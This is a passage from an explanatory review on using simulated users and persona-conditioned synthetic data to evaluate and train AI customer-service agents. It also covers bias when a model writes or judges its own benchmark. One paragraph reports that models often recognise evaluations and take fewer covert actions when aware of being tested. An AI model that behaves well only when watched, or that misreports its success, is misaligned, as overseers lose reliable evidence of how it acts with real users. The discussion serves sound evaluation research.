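| Agent's calibration error (ECE) | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and disclosure moved towards the human values, but the simulated customer became too uncertain and showed less frustration, even though it was prompted to show it. The 6.3-point fall in the index is less decisive than it looks, because 3.9 points come from the error-reaction score, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1 and depends on rare behaviour. The rise in calibration error is more worrying. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that prompting is not a straightforward fix.

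Demographic details didn't help reliably either. Seshadri and colleagues added them to the simulated customer's prompt, for example that his name was Ramesh and he was from Mumbai. This reduced the average gap from Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same kind of prompt increased the gap for Kenyans by 8.6 points and hardly changed it for Nigerians. Even the improvement for India is doubtful, because the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, moving further from the Indian participants' 46.2%. The average gap could still shrink because the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each prompt change.

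### Adding difficult traits

Some researchers simulate difficult customers rather than average ones. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, He, Kumar and colleagues (2025) make simulated users impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. When they set the trait through a prompt, annotators saw less of it at the end of the conversation than at the start in 94.3% of cases. A simulated user prompted to be impatient may therefore be agreeable by the time the agent makes a mistake.

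To keep the trait going, He and colleagues change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They take four pairs of replies to the same prompts, with one reply in each pair more impatient than the other. Subtracting the average activations of the calmer replies from those of the impatient ones gives a vector $P$ for impatience. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations $h$ at one layer:

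$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha P$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the customer more impatient. In just over half of the conversations with these users, the trait grew stronger.

He and colleagues used a small Llama model as the customer and tested four agents on τ-bench and two new domains. The table shows the percentage change in each agent's performance, averaged over the four traits:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
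|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −28.1 | −12.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −30.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.4 | −39.6 | −19.9 |

The paper's abstract gives average drops of 4–20%, but the averages in its table range from 2% to 40%. No trait caused the largest drop for every agent. In retail, impatience reduced GPT-5's performance by 62.6% and GLM-4.5's by only 2.6%.

We can't tell from these drops exactly what the agents did wrong. He et al. describe users who withhold information until the agent insists, and if a customer never gives the order number, even a perfect agent fails. A small model playing the user with altered activations may also get worse at remembering what it was supposed to ask for.

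Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, rule out most of this. They split each customer's goal into pieces of information and track which ones the customer has mentioned. The customer can't leave until it has mentioned them all, and if a final check finds something missing, they rerun the conversation. They also add four kinds of difficult behaviour: asking for services that don't exist, going off on tangents, getting angry at failures and delays, and sending incomplete messages. For the tangents, they give the customer a random persona from Persona Hub and have it complain if the agent ignores its remarks.

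These are the success rates on 157 τ-bench tasks for three of the five agents:

| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

Tangents reduced performance the most, partly because each conversation was limited to 30 steps, and an agent that chats about holidays has fewer left for the booking. Impatience barely affected GPT-4.1-mini, whereas in He and colleagues' study, impatient customers cut GPT-4o's performance in retail by 25.9%. The comparison is loose because the agents and the forms of impatience differ, but it suggests that anger does less harm than the missing information that can come with it.

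### A harder test isn't necessarily a more realistic one

Both teams present their difficult customers as realistic, but their evidence comes from annotators who compared simulators with one another. Nine annotators preferred Shim and colleagues' simulator to a prompted one about 70% of the time, and He and colleagues' method won 63% of its comparisons. Neither result shows that the preferred simulator resembles a real customer. He and colleagues' instructions also described impatience as "noticeable escalation", so annotators may have chosen the more dramatic customer.

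In two collections of real support conversations, He and colleagues found that the four traits were rare, and they had to duplicate or rewrite examples to get enough strong ones. A test in which every customer is impatient can still find weaknesses worth fixing, but it doesn't measure the bank's usual success rate because it overrepresents a rare group.

Simulated users can even be harder for an agent to deal with than real people, because they imitate people poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent did worse with all four specially trained user models than with human participants. Those models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, and the researchers blame the models' poor understanding of the instructions.

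Even if the success rates for real and simulated customers match, the bank still needs to compare the reasons for failure, task by task. Suppose its agent helps 64% of real customers and 78% of polite simulated ones. Making some of the simulated customers rude could bring the second figure down to 64% too. But if the agent fails real customers because they send three-word messages, and simulated ones because they insult it, training it to cope with insults won't help the real customers.

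### Tests that a model can recognise

Unrealistic simulated users can also reveal that a conversation is a test. In the 50-task comparison, 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages contained a long dash, against 1.7% of people's, and the persona prompt raised this to 73%. Models can often notice such signs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), models judged whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and both did better on agents' transcripts than on ordinary chats. This matters for safety tests because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. For example, an agent that never reveals account details to simulated fraudsters might be less careful with real ones. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming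 Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested, and more when they were less aware.

### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are still useful. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people for 495 conversations, while one run of each of their 31 simulators produced 5,115 in total. A developer can also rerun the same simulated customers after every change to an agent, which is hardly possible with people because they remember the task.

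Comparing agents is easier than predicting their exact success rates, because an overly polite simulator is polite to every agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared the rankings with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, while the one with the highest combined score for realism and ranking ordered about 26 correctly. These rankings are accurate enough to rule out a weak agent, but not to choose between two similar ones.

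Simulated users can be useful in training despite their flaws. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that an assistant trained with them learned ways of asking questions that carried over to people, although real participants' patience followed a pattern the simulation didn't include.

Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several user models, since a small lead may disappear when a different model simulates the customer. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then checking whether the ranking holds when people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The bank could reject a new version of its agent if it did clearly worse with three different simulators. Before claiming that the agent resolves 78% of disputes, the bank would need results from real customers, and even a small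 sample can help correct the simulated figure.

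## Does training on persona-conditioned data make better agents?

Models usually improve when developers train them on persona-conditioned data. It is harder to show that the personas cause the improvement, because such data also includes new tasks and answers from a stronger model. A clean test would compare two datasets that differ only in whether the prompts contained personas, and researchers have rarely run one.

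### The early results

Persona Hub became well known partly for a result in mathematics. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write a problem for each of 1.09 million personas, then trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 1.07 million of these problems with solutions. The trained model solved 64.9% of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about as good as a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. But Ge and colleagues compared it with other published models, not with the same model trained on a million problems written without personas. Training on a million worked solutions from a much stronger model would probably improve a small model's mathematics a lot even without personas.

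Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (2024), used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub to generate mathematics problems, coding tasks and instructions with exact constraints, such as a word limit. In an ablation that left out all the persona data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on twelve tests fell from 60.1 to 58.6.

The whole drop in the average comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact constraints. The score on that test fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Spread over twelve tests, those 19.2 points lower the average by 1.6, slightly more than the actual fall of 1.5. The ablation removed the personas and the practice with constraints together, so the personas may have contributed nothing. To find out, the developers would have had to generate the same constraints without personas.

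### From a persona to a digital life

In newer pipelines for agents, the persona determines much more than the wording of a prompt. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, from October 2026, describes a pipeline that builds a simulated digital life around each one:

1. **Persona.** A model writes a profile from sampled demographics and personality scores. Ages cluster between 25 and 35, so Derek, at 68, would be an unusual user.
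2. **Contacts.** The pipeline gives each persona a network of 10–14 people.
3. **Digital life.** It fills simulated apps with weeks of emails, calendar events, documents and messages. It creates contacts before the emails that mention them, so that the details agree.
4. **Tasks.** A model reads a summary of this digital life and proposes goals that need only the tools and contacts in it. It then rewrites them as requests a user might type and plans any missing material, such as an email thread that a task depends on.
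5. **Rubrics.** The pipeline generates criteria for checking whether the agent succeeded.
6. **Attempts.** An agent works on the tasks in the simulated apps. If it messages one of the contacts, a model writes a reply that fits the contact's profile.
7. **Removal of bad trajectories.** A trajectory is the record of one attempt. Filters remove those in which the agent failed, the text is incoherent or somebody gives away that the situation is artificial. A judge removes those in which the agent made something up or wrongly reported success. Even in the remaining trajectories, the developers exclude bad steps, such as a faulty tool call, from training.

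Derek's simulated inbox might contain a reminder about the gas bill and a message from his sister about Tuesday's visit. The persona here mainly keeps the facts consistent, which matters more than a convincing voice when an agent has to search the inbox.

Muse Glimmer did well on some agent benchmarks. On τ³-Banking, where an agent searches a bank's policy documents to answer customers, it scored 23.5, against 16.7 and 15.1 for two open models of similar size. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a desktop computer, it scored 65.9, while one of those models scored 75.6.

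These scores can't show what the personas contributed, because Muse Glimmer also learned by imitating Muse Spark, a larger Meta model, and through reinforcement learning. Some of the tests also resemble the training data. GAIA2, on which Muse Glimmer beat both rivals, takes place in simulated email, calendar and messaging apps, as the training data does.

### What the same money buys

Persona-conditioned data is clearly cheaper than human data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They trained three open models of 7–8 billion parameters on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. The models were trained to give helpful answers or summarise posts, not to act as agents with tools.

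To make each synthetic pair, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project received a random Persona Hub persona and wrote an opening message or a post, then two responses to the message or two summaries of the post. A larger model voted 32 times on which was better. Each helpfulness pair cost about $0.01 and each summary pair about $0.02. Voting accounted for nearly all of the cost. In the helpfulness set, generating the text cost $16 and judging it cost $1,053.

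For human data, Banerjee and colleagues assumed $1.30 per example, based on what an earlier project had paid its annotators. That is only an estimate, but their conclusions held for any price between $1.00 and $1.60. The same budget therefore buys very different amounts of helpfulness data:

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 |
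| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

Models trained on synthetic data made most of their progress with the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped improving. One model, Olmo-3-7B, got worse: its helpfulness win rate (the share of its answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer) fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when the budget reached $1,000. Tens of thousands of additional personas apparently added little once the model had learned what it could from this generator's data.

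Human data matched synthetic data on helpfulness only at a cost of $13,000, and for only two of the three models. It never matched synthetic data on summarisation. The number of examples can't fully explain this, since about 5,200 synthetic summary pairs, costing $100, produced most of the improvement, while 10,000 human pairs never reached the same level. Human datasets also varied in quality, and one built from Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training.

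Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95–99% of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic examples are so much cheaper that even the 99% mixture contained about 1.3 of them for every human one. Llama-3.1-8B won 52–56% of summary comparisons when trained on the mixtures, against 59% with human data alone and 72% in the best synthetic run.

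A language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the comparisons behind all these win rates. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the model 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, almost as often as they agreed with each other (80%). On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so even people found it hard to tell which was better. The synthetic data may also have an advantage because a language model chose its preferred answers, and judges can favour models trained on the preferences of related judges.

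None of the runs, including those in the appendix, used synthetic data written without personas, so we can't tell from the results whether the personas helped. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since the generator tended to fall back on a few templates whatever the persona, according to the appendix, and Banerjee and colleagues discarded many helpfulness conversations for containing overused phrases.

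Few studies test the trained model with people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* trained an assistant on simulated users to decide when to offer help, then tested it with 34 participants. Participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their trust and satisfaction grew over several sessions. But the assistant also adapted to each participant's feedback, so these results can't be attributed to training on simulated users alone.

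### Evolving more human customers

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It presents Persona Policies, a method for making simulated customers behave more like people, and compares an agent trained on these customers with one trained on ordinary simulated customers. A persona policy is a block of instructions about how to communicate, which the researchers append to the customer's prompt without changing the customer's task.

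Like Paglieri and colleagues, the researchers evolve the program that writes the personas. The program contains a list of behaviours, which starts with terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. A model reads the customer's task and proposes up to ten personas, choosing which of the behaviours each one has. It then expands each persona into detailed instructions, which a simulated user follows in a conversation with an agent.

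To score the result, the researchers turn the customer's side of each conversation into 19 numbers, such as words per message and the rate of polite phrases. They calculate two scores from these "fingerprints", which follow the four behavioural dimensions of Zhou and colleagues.

**Human-likeness** is the average probability of "human" that a classifier assigns to the new conversations. The classifier was trained to distinguish real customers' fingerprints from those of the default simulated user.

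**Coverage** measures whether the personas spread over the range of human behaviour. Let $F$ be the fingerprints of the personas for one task and $H$ those of the real people. The error adds the average distance from a person to the nearest persona and the average distance from a persona to the nearest person:

$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{f \in F} \lVert h - f \rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \min_{h \in H} \lVert f - h \rVert$$

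$$\text{coverage} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{err}}{2d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two people. Suppose, in an invented example with a single feature, that three people average 3, 9 and 15 words per message, so $d$ is 8:

| Personas' words per message | Person to nearest persona | Persona to nearest person | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 55, 55 | 46 | 40 | 0 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
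| 3, 9, 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 9, 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row has far too many terse customers but still gets a perfect score, because the formula uses only the nearest neighbour. High coverage therefore doesn't mean the personas appear in realistic proportions.

The program's fitness is a weighted average of the two scores, and coverage gets more weight as the number of personas grows from five to ten. Gemini 3 Flash reads a critique of the best and worst conversations and rewrites the program. The researchers repeat this up to 70 times and keep the version that does best on a separate set of tasks.

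These are the results for the shopping tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with one of the three models that played the customer. The last column compares average behaviour with people's, using the Dice score from Zhou and colleagues' index:

| Customer | Human-likeness | Coverage | Match with people's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.61 | 87.8 |
| Default simulated user | 0.11 | 0.05 | 35.1 |
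| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 | 37.2 |
| Persona program before evolution | 0.36 | 0.02 | 39.8 |
| Persona program after evolution | 0.78 | 0.60 | 76.5 |

Simply asking a model for ten different people hardly changed how the simulated customers behaved. Nearly all of the improvement came from evolving the personas, which replaced general traits with specific instructions, such as giving one piece of information per message. The evolved personas' coverage appears close to people's, but the comparison favors the personas because the researchers calculated their coverage from groups of ten and people's from groups of three.

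One evolved persona is a retired teacher who squints at a tablet through reading glasses and resents having to use it. The simulated user's instructions are to withhold the order number and complain about the screen, and the classifier gave the resulting conversation a 97.5% chance of being human. A  precise legal clerk persona with the same task got 25%. Some of the bank's customers write like that clerk, and selecting for human-likeness disfavors personas like them.

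### Does the program only fool its own classifier?

The classifier learned to distinguish people from one particular simulated user, so a program could raise its score by avoiding that user's habits in ways that no person would. The results on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, suggest that this can happen. The evolved personas matched people on human-likeness (0.99 for both) but matched people's average behaviour much less closely, at 49.7 against 81.4. They were also slightly further from people than the default simulated user in how they disclosed information and asked for clarification.

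The researchers reply that the coverage score is meant to penalise personas unlike any real person. They also repeated the evolution with sentence embeddings in place of the 19 features and again reached high human-likeness, 0.70 against 0.78. In a third run, they started from polite, patient and trusting behaviours, and the program still produced difficult customers, so the difficulty must have come from the scores and not from the initial list.

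The embedding result is weaker than it seems because the researchers used the same new classifier to select the new personas and to score them. It shows that evolution can produce personas that score well on either classifier, but not that personas evolved for one would score well on the other. The appendix also reports that, with embeddings, people's fingerprints didn't overlap with those of any simulated user. For this run, the researchers dropped the half of the coverage error that penalises personas for being far from any person.

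The best reply is a blinded test in which annotators read shopping conversations and judged whether the customer was a human or a bot, or said they couldn't tell. The researchers excluded four of the 20 annotators for not finishing the study or for missing an obvious bot, which left 16 annotators and 87 conversations. The annotators called the evolved personas human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulated user 46.5%.

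The advantage over the default user is much too large to be chance. The tie with real people is less certain, because 87 conversations give only about 29 per group if the groups were equal, so a true difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. The classifier's scores correlated with the annotators' judgements at 0.49, so it measures something people recognise, though imperfectly. Even a perfect result would show only that the messages look human, and typing errors and lower-case letters can achieve that without making the customer's decisions realistic.

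### The agent in 239 live chats

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4 31B on successful customer-service conversations, one using only the default simulated user and the other using a mixture of default and evolved users. Both copies trained on the same amount of data for the same number of steps, so any advantage of the second can't be explained by its having seen more examples.

They first tested both agents with He and colleagues' impatient, confused, sceptical and incoherent customers. The average success rate on 40 shopping tasks rose from 21.3% to 25.0%. If each task ran once with each type of customer, successes rose from 34 to 40 out of 160 conversations, and five of the six extra successes came with confused customers.

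Then 36 people took the customer's role in live chats, without knowing which agent they had. The researchers collected 116 chats with the default-trained agent and 123 with the persona-trained one:

| Result | Default-trained | Persona-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought it succeeded | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent did something unwanted | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |

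The "+23%" boost in task success reported in the abstract is a relative increase. The success rate rose by 6.9 percentage points, from 29.5% to 36.4%, which means about seven more successes in every 100 chats.

Treating the chats as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.364 \times 0.636}{123} + \frac{0.295 \times 0.705}{116}} \approx 0.061$$

The 95% interval then runs from about −5 to +19 points. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time. The fall in unwanted actions is also uncertain, with an interval from roughly zero to 17 points. The chats weren't fully independent, because each participant had several.

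The researchers also report an odds ratio of 2.06 after adjusting for the task, which they describe as doubling the odds of success. The unadjusted odds (successes per failure) are 0.57 for the persona-trained agent and 0.42 for the other, a ratio of only 1.37, with an interval of about 0.8 to 2.4.

The two ratios can differ so much for two reasons. By chance, the persona-trained agent may have had more of the hard tasks. Pooling easy and hard tasks also tends to shrink odds ratios toward 1. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, and training doubles its odds on both. Its success rates rise to 18% and 89%. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate goes from 45% to about 54%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.4.

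Adjusting for the task is reasonable, but it leaves only about four chats per agent for each of the 30 tasks, and tasks that both agents always failed don't help estimate the ratio. The results section gives no interval for the 2.06. If the adjusted estimate were as precise as the unadjusted one, the interval would run from 1.2 to 3.5. If the standard error were a third larger, the interval would include 1 (no effect). Without this adjustment, a study would need about 720 chats per agent, six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points.

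The live study also partly resembled the training, because a language model showed participants suggestion cards during each chat, one cooperative and one resistant. The resistant card might suggest doubting the agent or withholding a detail, as the evolved personas do. Participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the cards, but customers who contact the bank get no such suggestions.

### Simulated customers against recorded ones

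*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic conversations with real ones at equal scale. The pipeline starts with a real question that someone asked a chatbot. A model infers who might have asked it, then writes a scenario and a set of "connected memories", which are facts about the situation that the simulated user can reveal later. The persona combines an occupation, a personality type, a level of technical skill and areas of knowledge. The simulated user then talks to a working agent, which can't see the persona, scenario or memories.

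After filtering, 6,300 conversations remained. Lv and colleagues trained two models on them and tested both on their own benchmark, PersonaForge-Bench, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a problem and a language model scores the agent. The overall score of MiMo-V2-Flash rose from 60.4% to 76.1%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 76.2% to 80.3%. For Qwen, they also tried other training data and removed parts of the persona:

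| Training data for Qwen3.5-27B | Change from the untrained model, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaForge | +4.1 | +1.9 to +6.4 |
| PersonaForge without connected memories | +2.7 | – |
| PersonaForge without flaws and traits | +2.0 | – |
| Persona chosen first, question written for it | +1.2 | −1.6 to +4.2 |
| Recorded conversations with real users | −0.6 | – |
| APIGen-MT, external conversations with tools | −2.7 | −6.0 to +0.7 |
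| ToolACE, external single requests with tools | −5.5 | −9.4 to −1.6 |

Training on the synthetic conversations gave a score 4.7 points higher than training on the recorded ones. This doesn't mean that simulated users are better than real users for training, because the real users' messages in the "replay" data were fixed in advance and couldn't react to the agent, while the simulated user could. A fairer comparison would have used real users talking to the agent live. The agent may also have performed better in one set than in the other, which matters because the trained model learns to imitate the agent's side of the conversation.

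The benchmark favours this kind of training because its simulated users also hold back information and correct the agent. When Lv and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, the trained models completed tasks as well as before but did worse than their untrained versions on response quality and choice of tools. Some of the improvement therefore depends on which model simulates the user.

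The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark from another team, provides better evidence of transfer because it uses scripted users and fixed rules instead of a judge. A version of Qwen trained on the same data with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, rose from 63.0% to 65.3%, or about 18 more of the 800 tasks. The gain is small, but it can't be due to a sympathetic judge.

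The persona-first row is the most informative about personas. Its data had the same kinds of persona, the same filters and the same number of examples, but the question came from the persona rather than a real person. The 1.2-point gain could be due to chance, and tool choice got significantly worse. Lv and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from building the persona around a real question and that "the persona machinery alone" can't explain it.

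In the finance example, the persona-first method produced an estate agent with three unrelated money questions. Working backwards produced a finance manager with three questions about the same company purchase, which gave the simulated user much more to reveal over a conversation. But the intervals for the two methods overlap, and the true difference could be small.

Removing the connected memories lowered the score by 1.4 points, and removing the flaws and traits lowered it by 2.1. Both drops are about the size of the margin of error. Even without flaws and traits, training on the data gave half of the full version's gain over the untrained model. Every version included some persona, so the experiments don't show how well training on the same real questions would have worked without one.

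### Isolating the persona's contribution

The missing experiment is simple to describe. The bank would take one list of scenarios and target scores and generate a training set from each of these prompts:

| The prompt contains | Comparison that it allows |
|---|---|
| Scenario and score only | The baseline |
| The same, plus irrelevant text as long as a persona | Whether any extra text increases variety |
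| The same, plus a random persona | What a persona adds beyond extra text |
| The same, plus a persona that fits the scenario | Whether the match matters |
| The same, plus instructions such as "give one detail at a time" | Whether behaviour matters more than biography |

Everything else has to stay the same, including the generator and the model that writes the agent's replies. Both sets also need the same number of examples for each scenario and score. The bank must equalise these numbers after filtering, because a filter that removes near-copies would delete more of the set without personas. It should also report how many samples it had to generate for each set. If personas only reduce the number of near-copies, they save money but may not make a better agent.

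Each dataset needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce agents whose scores differ by a few points. The final test should use real customers, or at least a simulated user that doesn't resemble any of the prompts. Otherwise, an agent trained on customers who withhold details will have an advantage when the simulated customers in the test also withhold details.

Testing five versions of the agent on 720 live chats each would require 3,600 conversations. The bank could begin with the agent's simpler job of rating urgency. Every version can rate the same real messages, so none gets a harder set, and staff need to score each message only once.

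## When does a synthetic benchmark favour the model that made it?

Suppose the bank wants to choose between two agents but has no real messages to test them on. It could have a language model write the test. If one of the agents runs on that same model, though, the comparison may be unfair even when every message looks realistic. This is a form of circularity, in which a result follows from choices built into the data or the judge and not from the agents' ability. There are four main routes to it:

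| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The generator is also the model under test | GPT writes 500 messages with urgency scores, then GPT and Claude compete to predict the scores |
| The judge is also the model under test | Claude grades replies from Claude and Gemini |
| The model under test learned from the generator's or judge's output | The bank trains a small model on GPT's replies, and GPT then compares it with a rival |
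| Training and test sets share personas, scenarios or prompts | The agent trains on Derek's lost card, and the test contains Derek's disputed charge |

A developer who uses one model for everything can easily introduce several of these flaws at once. Other flaws can distort results without favouring any particular model. For example, a developer may write difficulty into a persona and then treat it as a finding, or the wording may give away the score.

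### Splitting by persona and by scenario

Suppose the bank has 100 personas and generates one message per persona in each of 10 scenarios. It shuffles the 1,000 messages and puts 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. Each persona has 10 messages, so the chance that a test message's persona is missing from the training set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The agent has also trained on about 80 messages from each test message's scenario, so the test doesn't measure how it handles new customers or new problems.

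Setting aside 20 personas with all their messages gives a test with new people in familiar situations. To test both kinds of novelty, the bank also has to set aside some scenarios:

| | 8 training scenarios | 2 held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 80 training personas | 640 messages, for training | 160 messages: known people, new situations |
| 20 held-out personas | 160 messages: new people, known situations | 40 messages: new people, new situations |

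Only the 40 messages in the last cell combine new people with new situations. Comparing the two cells of 160 shows whether new people or new situations cause more trouble. Two scenarios are very few to generalise from, so the bank should repeat the exercise with different ones held out.

Persona collections contain many near-copies, so a retired coach driver of 67 could end up on the other side of the split from Derek. The bank therefore has to group similar personas before splitting them. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) splits its 1,200 personas so that close paraphrases stay on the same side. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' tool use, keeping all questions about one recorded run of the tools together.

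Lv and colleagues built PersonaForge's training and test data from different sources. They found no exact matches between 6,333 opening messages and the 138 test tasks, and an average similarity of 0.010 over all pairs. That average is weak evidence that there are no near-copies, because even a perfect copy of every test task would raise it by less than 0.0002 across the roughly 874,000 pairs. Each test task's highest similarity to any opening message is more informative.

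Overlap between training and test data can raise or lower scores. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, studied models that predict the next move in a dialogue, such as a question or a confirmation. Of the 78 studies they reviewed, four had split dialogues into overlapping pieces that could end up in both the training and test sets, and the method of splitting was unclear in 22. In their experiments, they gave models a labelled example from just before the test item. The models tended to copy its label, which helped when the dialogue continued with the same kind of move and hurt when it changed. When the example was in the prompt, overall accuracy changed by only −0.05 to +0.04, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

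The same pattern could occur at the bank. If it draws each message's score from five equally likely values, independently of the persona, another message from Derek has the same score as the test message 20% of the time. Suppose copying that other score raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the two match and lowers it by 5 points when they don't. The overall change is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0, even though the agent is relying on copying. If anxious personas mostly have 5s, the scores match more often and copying raises the test score. An unchanged score therefore doesn't prove that a split is clean.

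However the data is split, the training and test sets share the generator's patterns because the same model wrote both. Learning these patterns probably helped the Prometheus judge score higher than GPT-4 on GPT-4's own synthetic test. Only a test from another source can reveal this advantage.

### Three tests with three different winners

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a model writes, takes and marks a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The study used languages with relatively little training data because all three models translate major languages almost perfectly.

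For each text, Xu and colleagues turned the grades into ranks, with 1 the best. Let $\theta_{i,j}$ be the average rank of model $i$ on the test that model $j$ wrote and marked. The self-bias of model $i$, in a set $M$ of models, is

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1} \sum_{o \neq i} \theta_{i,o}$$

A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
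|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Every model comes first on the test it wrote. Claude has an average rank of 1.123 on its own test and 1.673 on the other two, a difference of −0.550, and it comes last on both of those. A developer who chose which model wrote the test would therefore also have chosen the winner.

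The formula somewhat overstates each model's bias, because a judge that raises its own rank also lowers the others'. For example, Claude ranks poorly on GPT-4.1's test partly because GPT-4.1 favours itself. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference rather than distance from the truth.

They also separated the two roles. In one version, the models wrote the texts but an independent translation metric scored the results. In another, people had written the texts and the models only judged:

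| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Every model favoured itself more when it both wrote the source texts and judged the translations than when it only wrote the texts. The change was largest for Claude, from −0.093 to −0.550. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only judged, using translations of human-written texts, so only Claude showed more bias in both roles together than in either role alone. This comparison is loose because the human-written texts were different from the ones the models wrote. Still, judging alone produced more bias than writing alone for all three models, so a developer who can replace the model in only one role should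 probably replace the judge.

### Why a model does well on its own texts

Part of the advantage comes from which texts a model writes. When Xu and colleagues asked for a text and a reference translation together, the models tended to write texts that they could translate well. On the independent metric, where lower is better, Gemini scored 2.73 on the Bemba texts it wrote with a reference and 8.49 on texts it wrote without one. But the bias remained when the models wrote no references.

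Xu and colleagues attribute a model's advantage on its own benchmark mainly to repetitive writing. Although their prompts gave each text a random topic, subtopic, length and style, a model's texts shared more wording with its own texts on other topics than with the other models' texts. Sequences of four words repeated at least ten times in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation makes the repetition less apparent. The repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's English translations of its own faulty Bemba texts, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude.

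Repetition can't explain Claude's results, though. Claude had the largest combined bias of the three, even though none of its texts had this fault and its vocabulary was the most varied. Most of that bias seems to come from Claude's judging.

To test the effect of variety, Xu and colleagues picked 50 of each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba, choosing those most like the model's other texts, those least like them, or a random set:

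| Texts | Gemini writes | GPT writes | Claude writes | Gemini writes and judges | GPT writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

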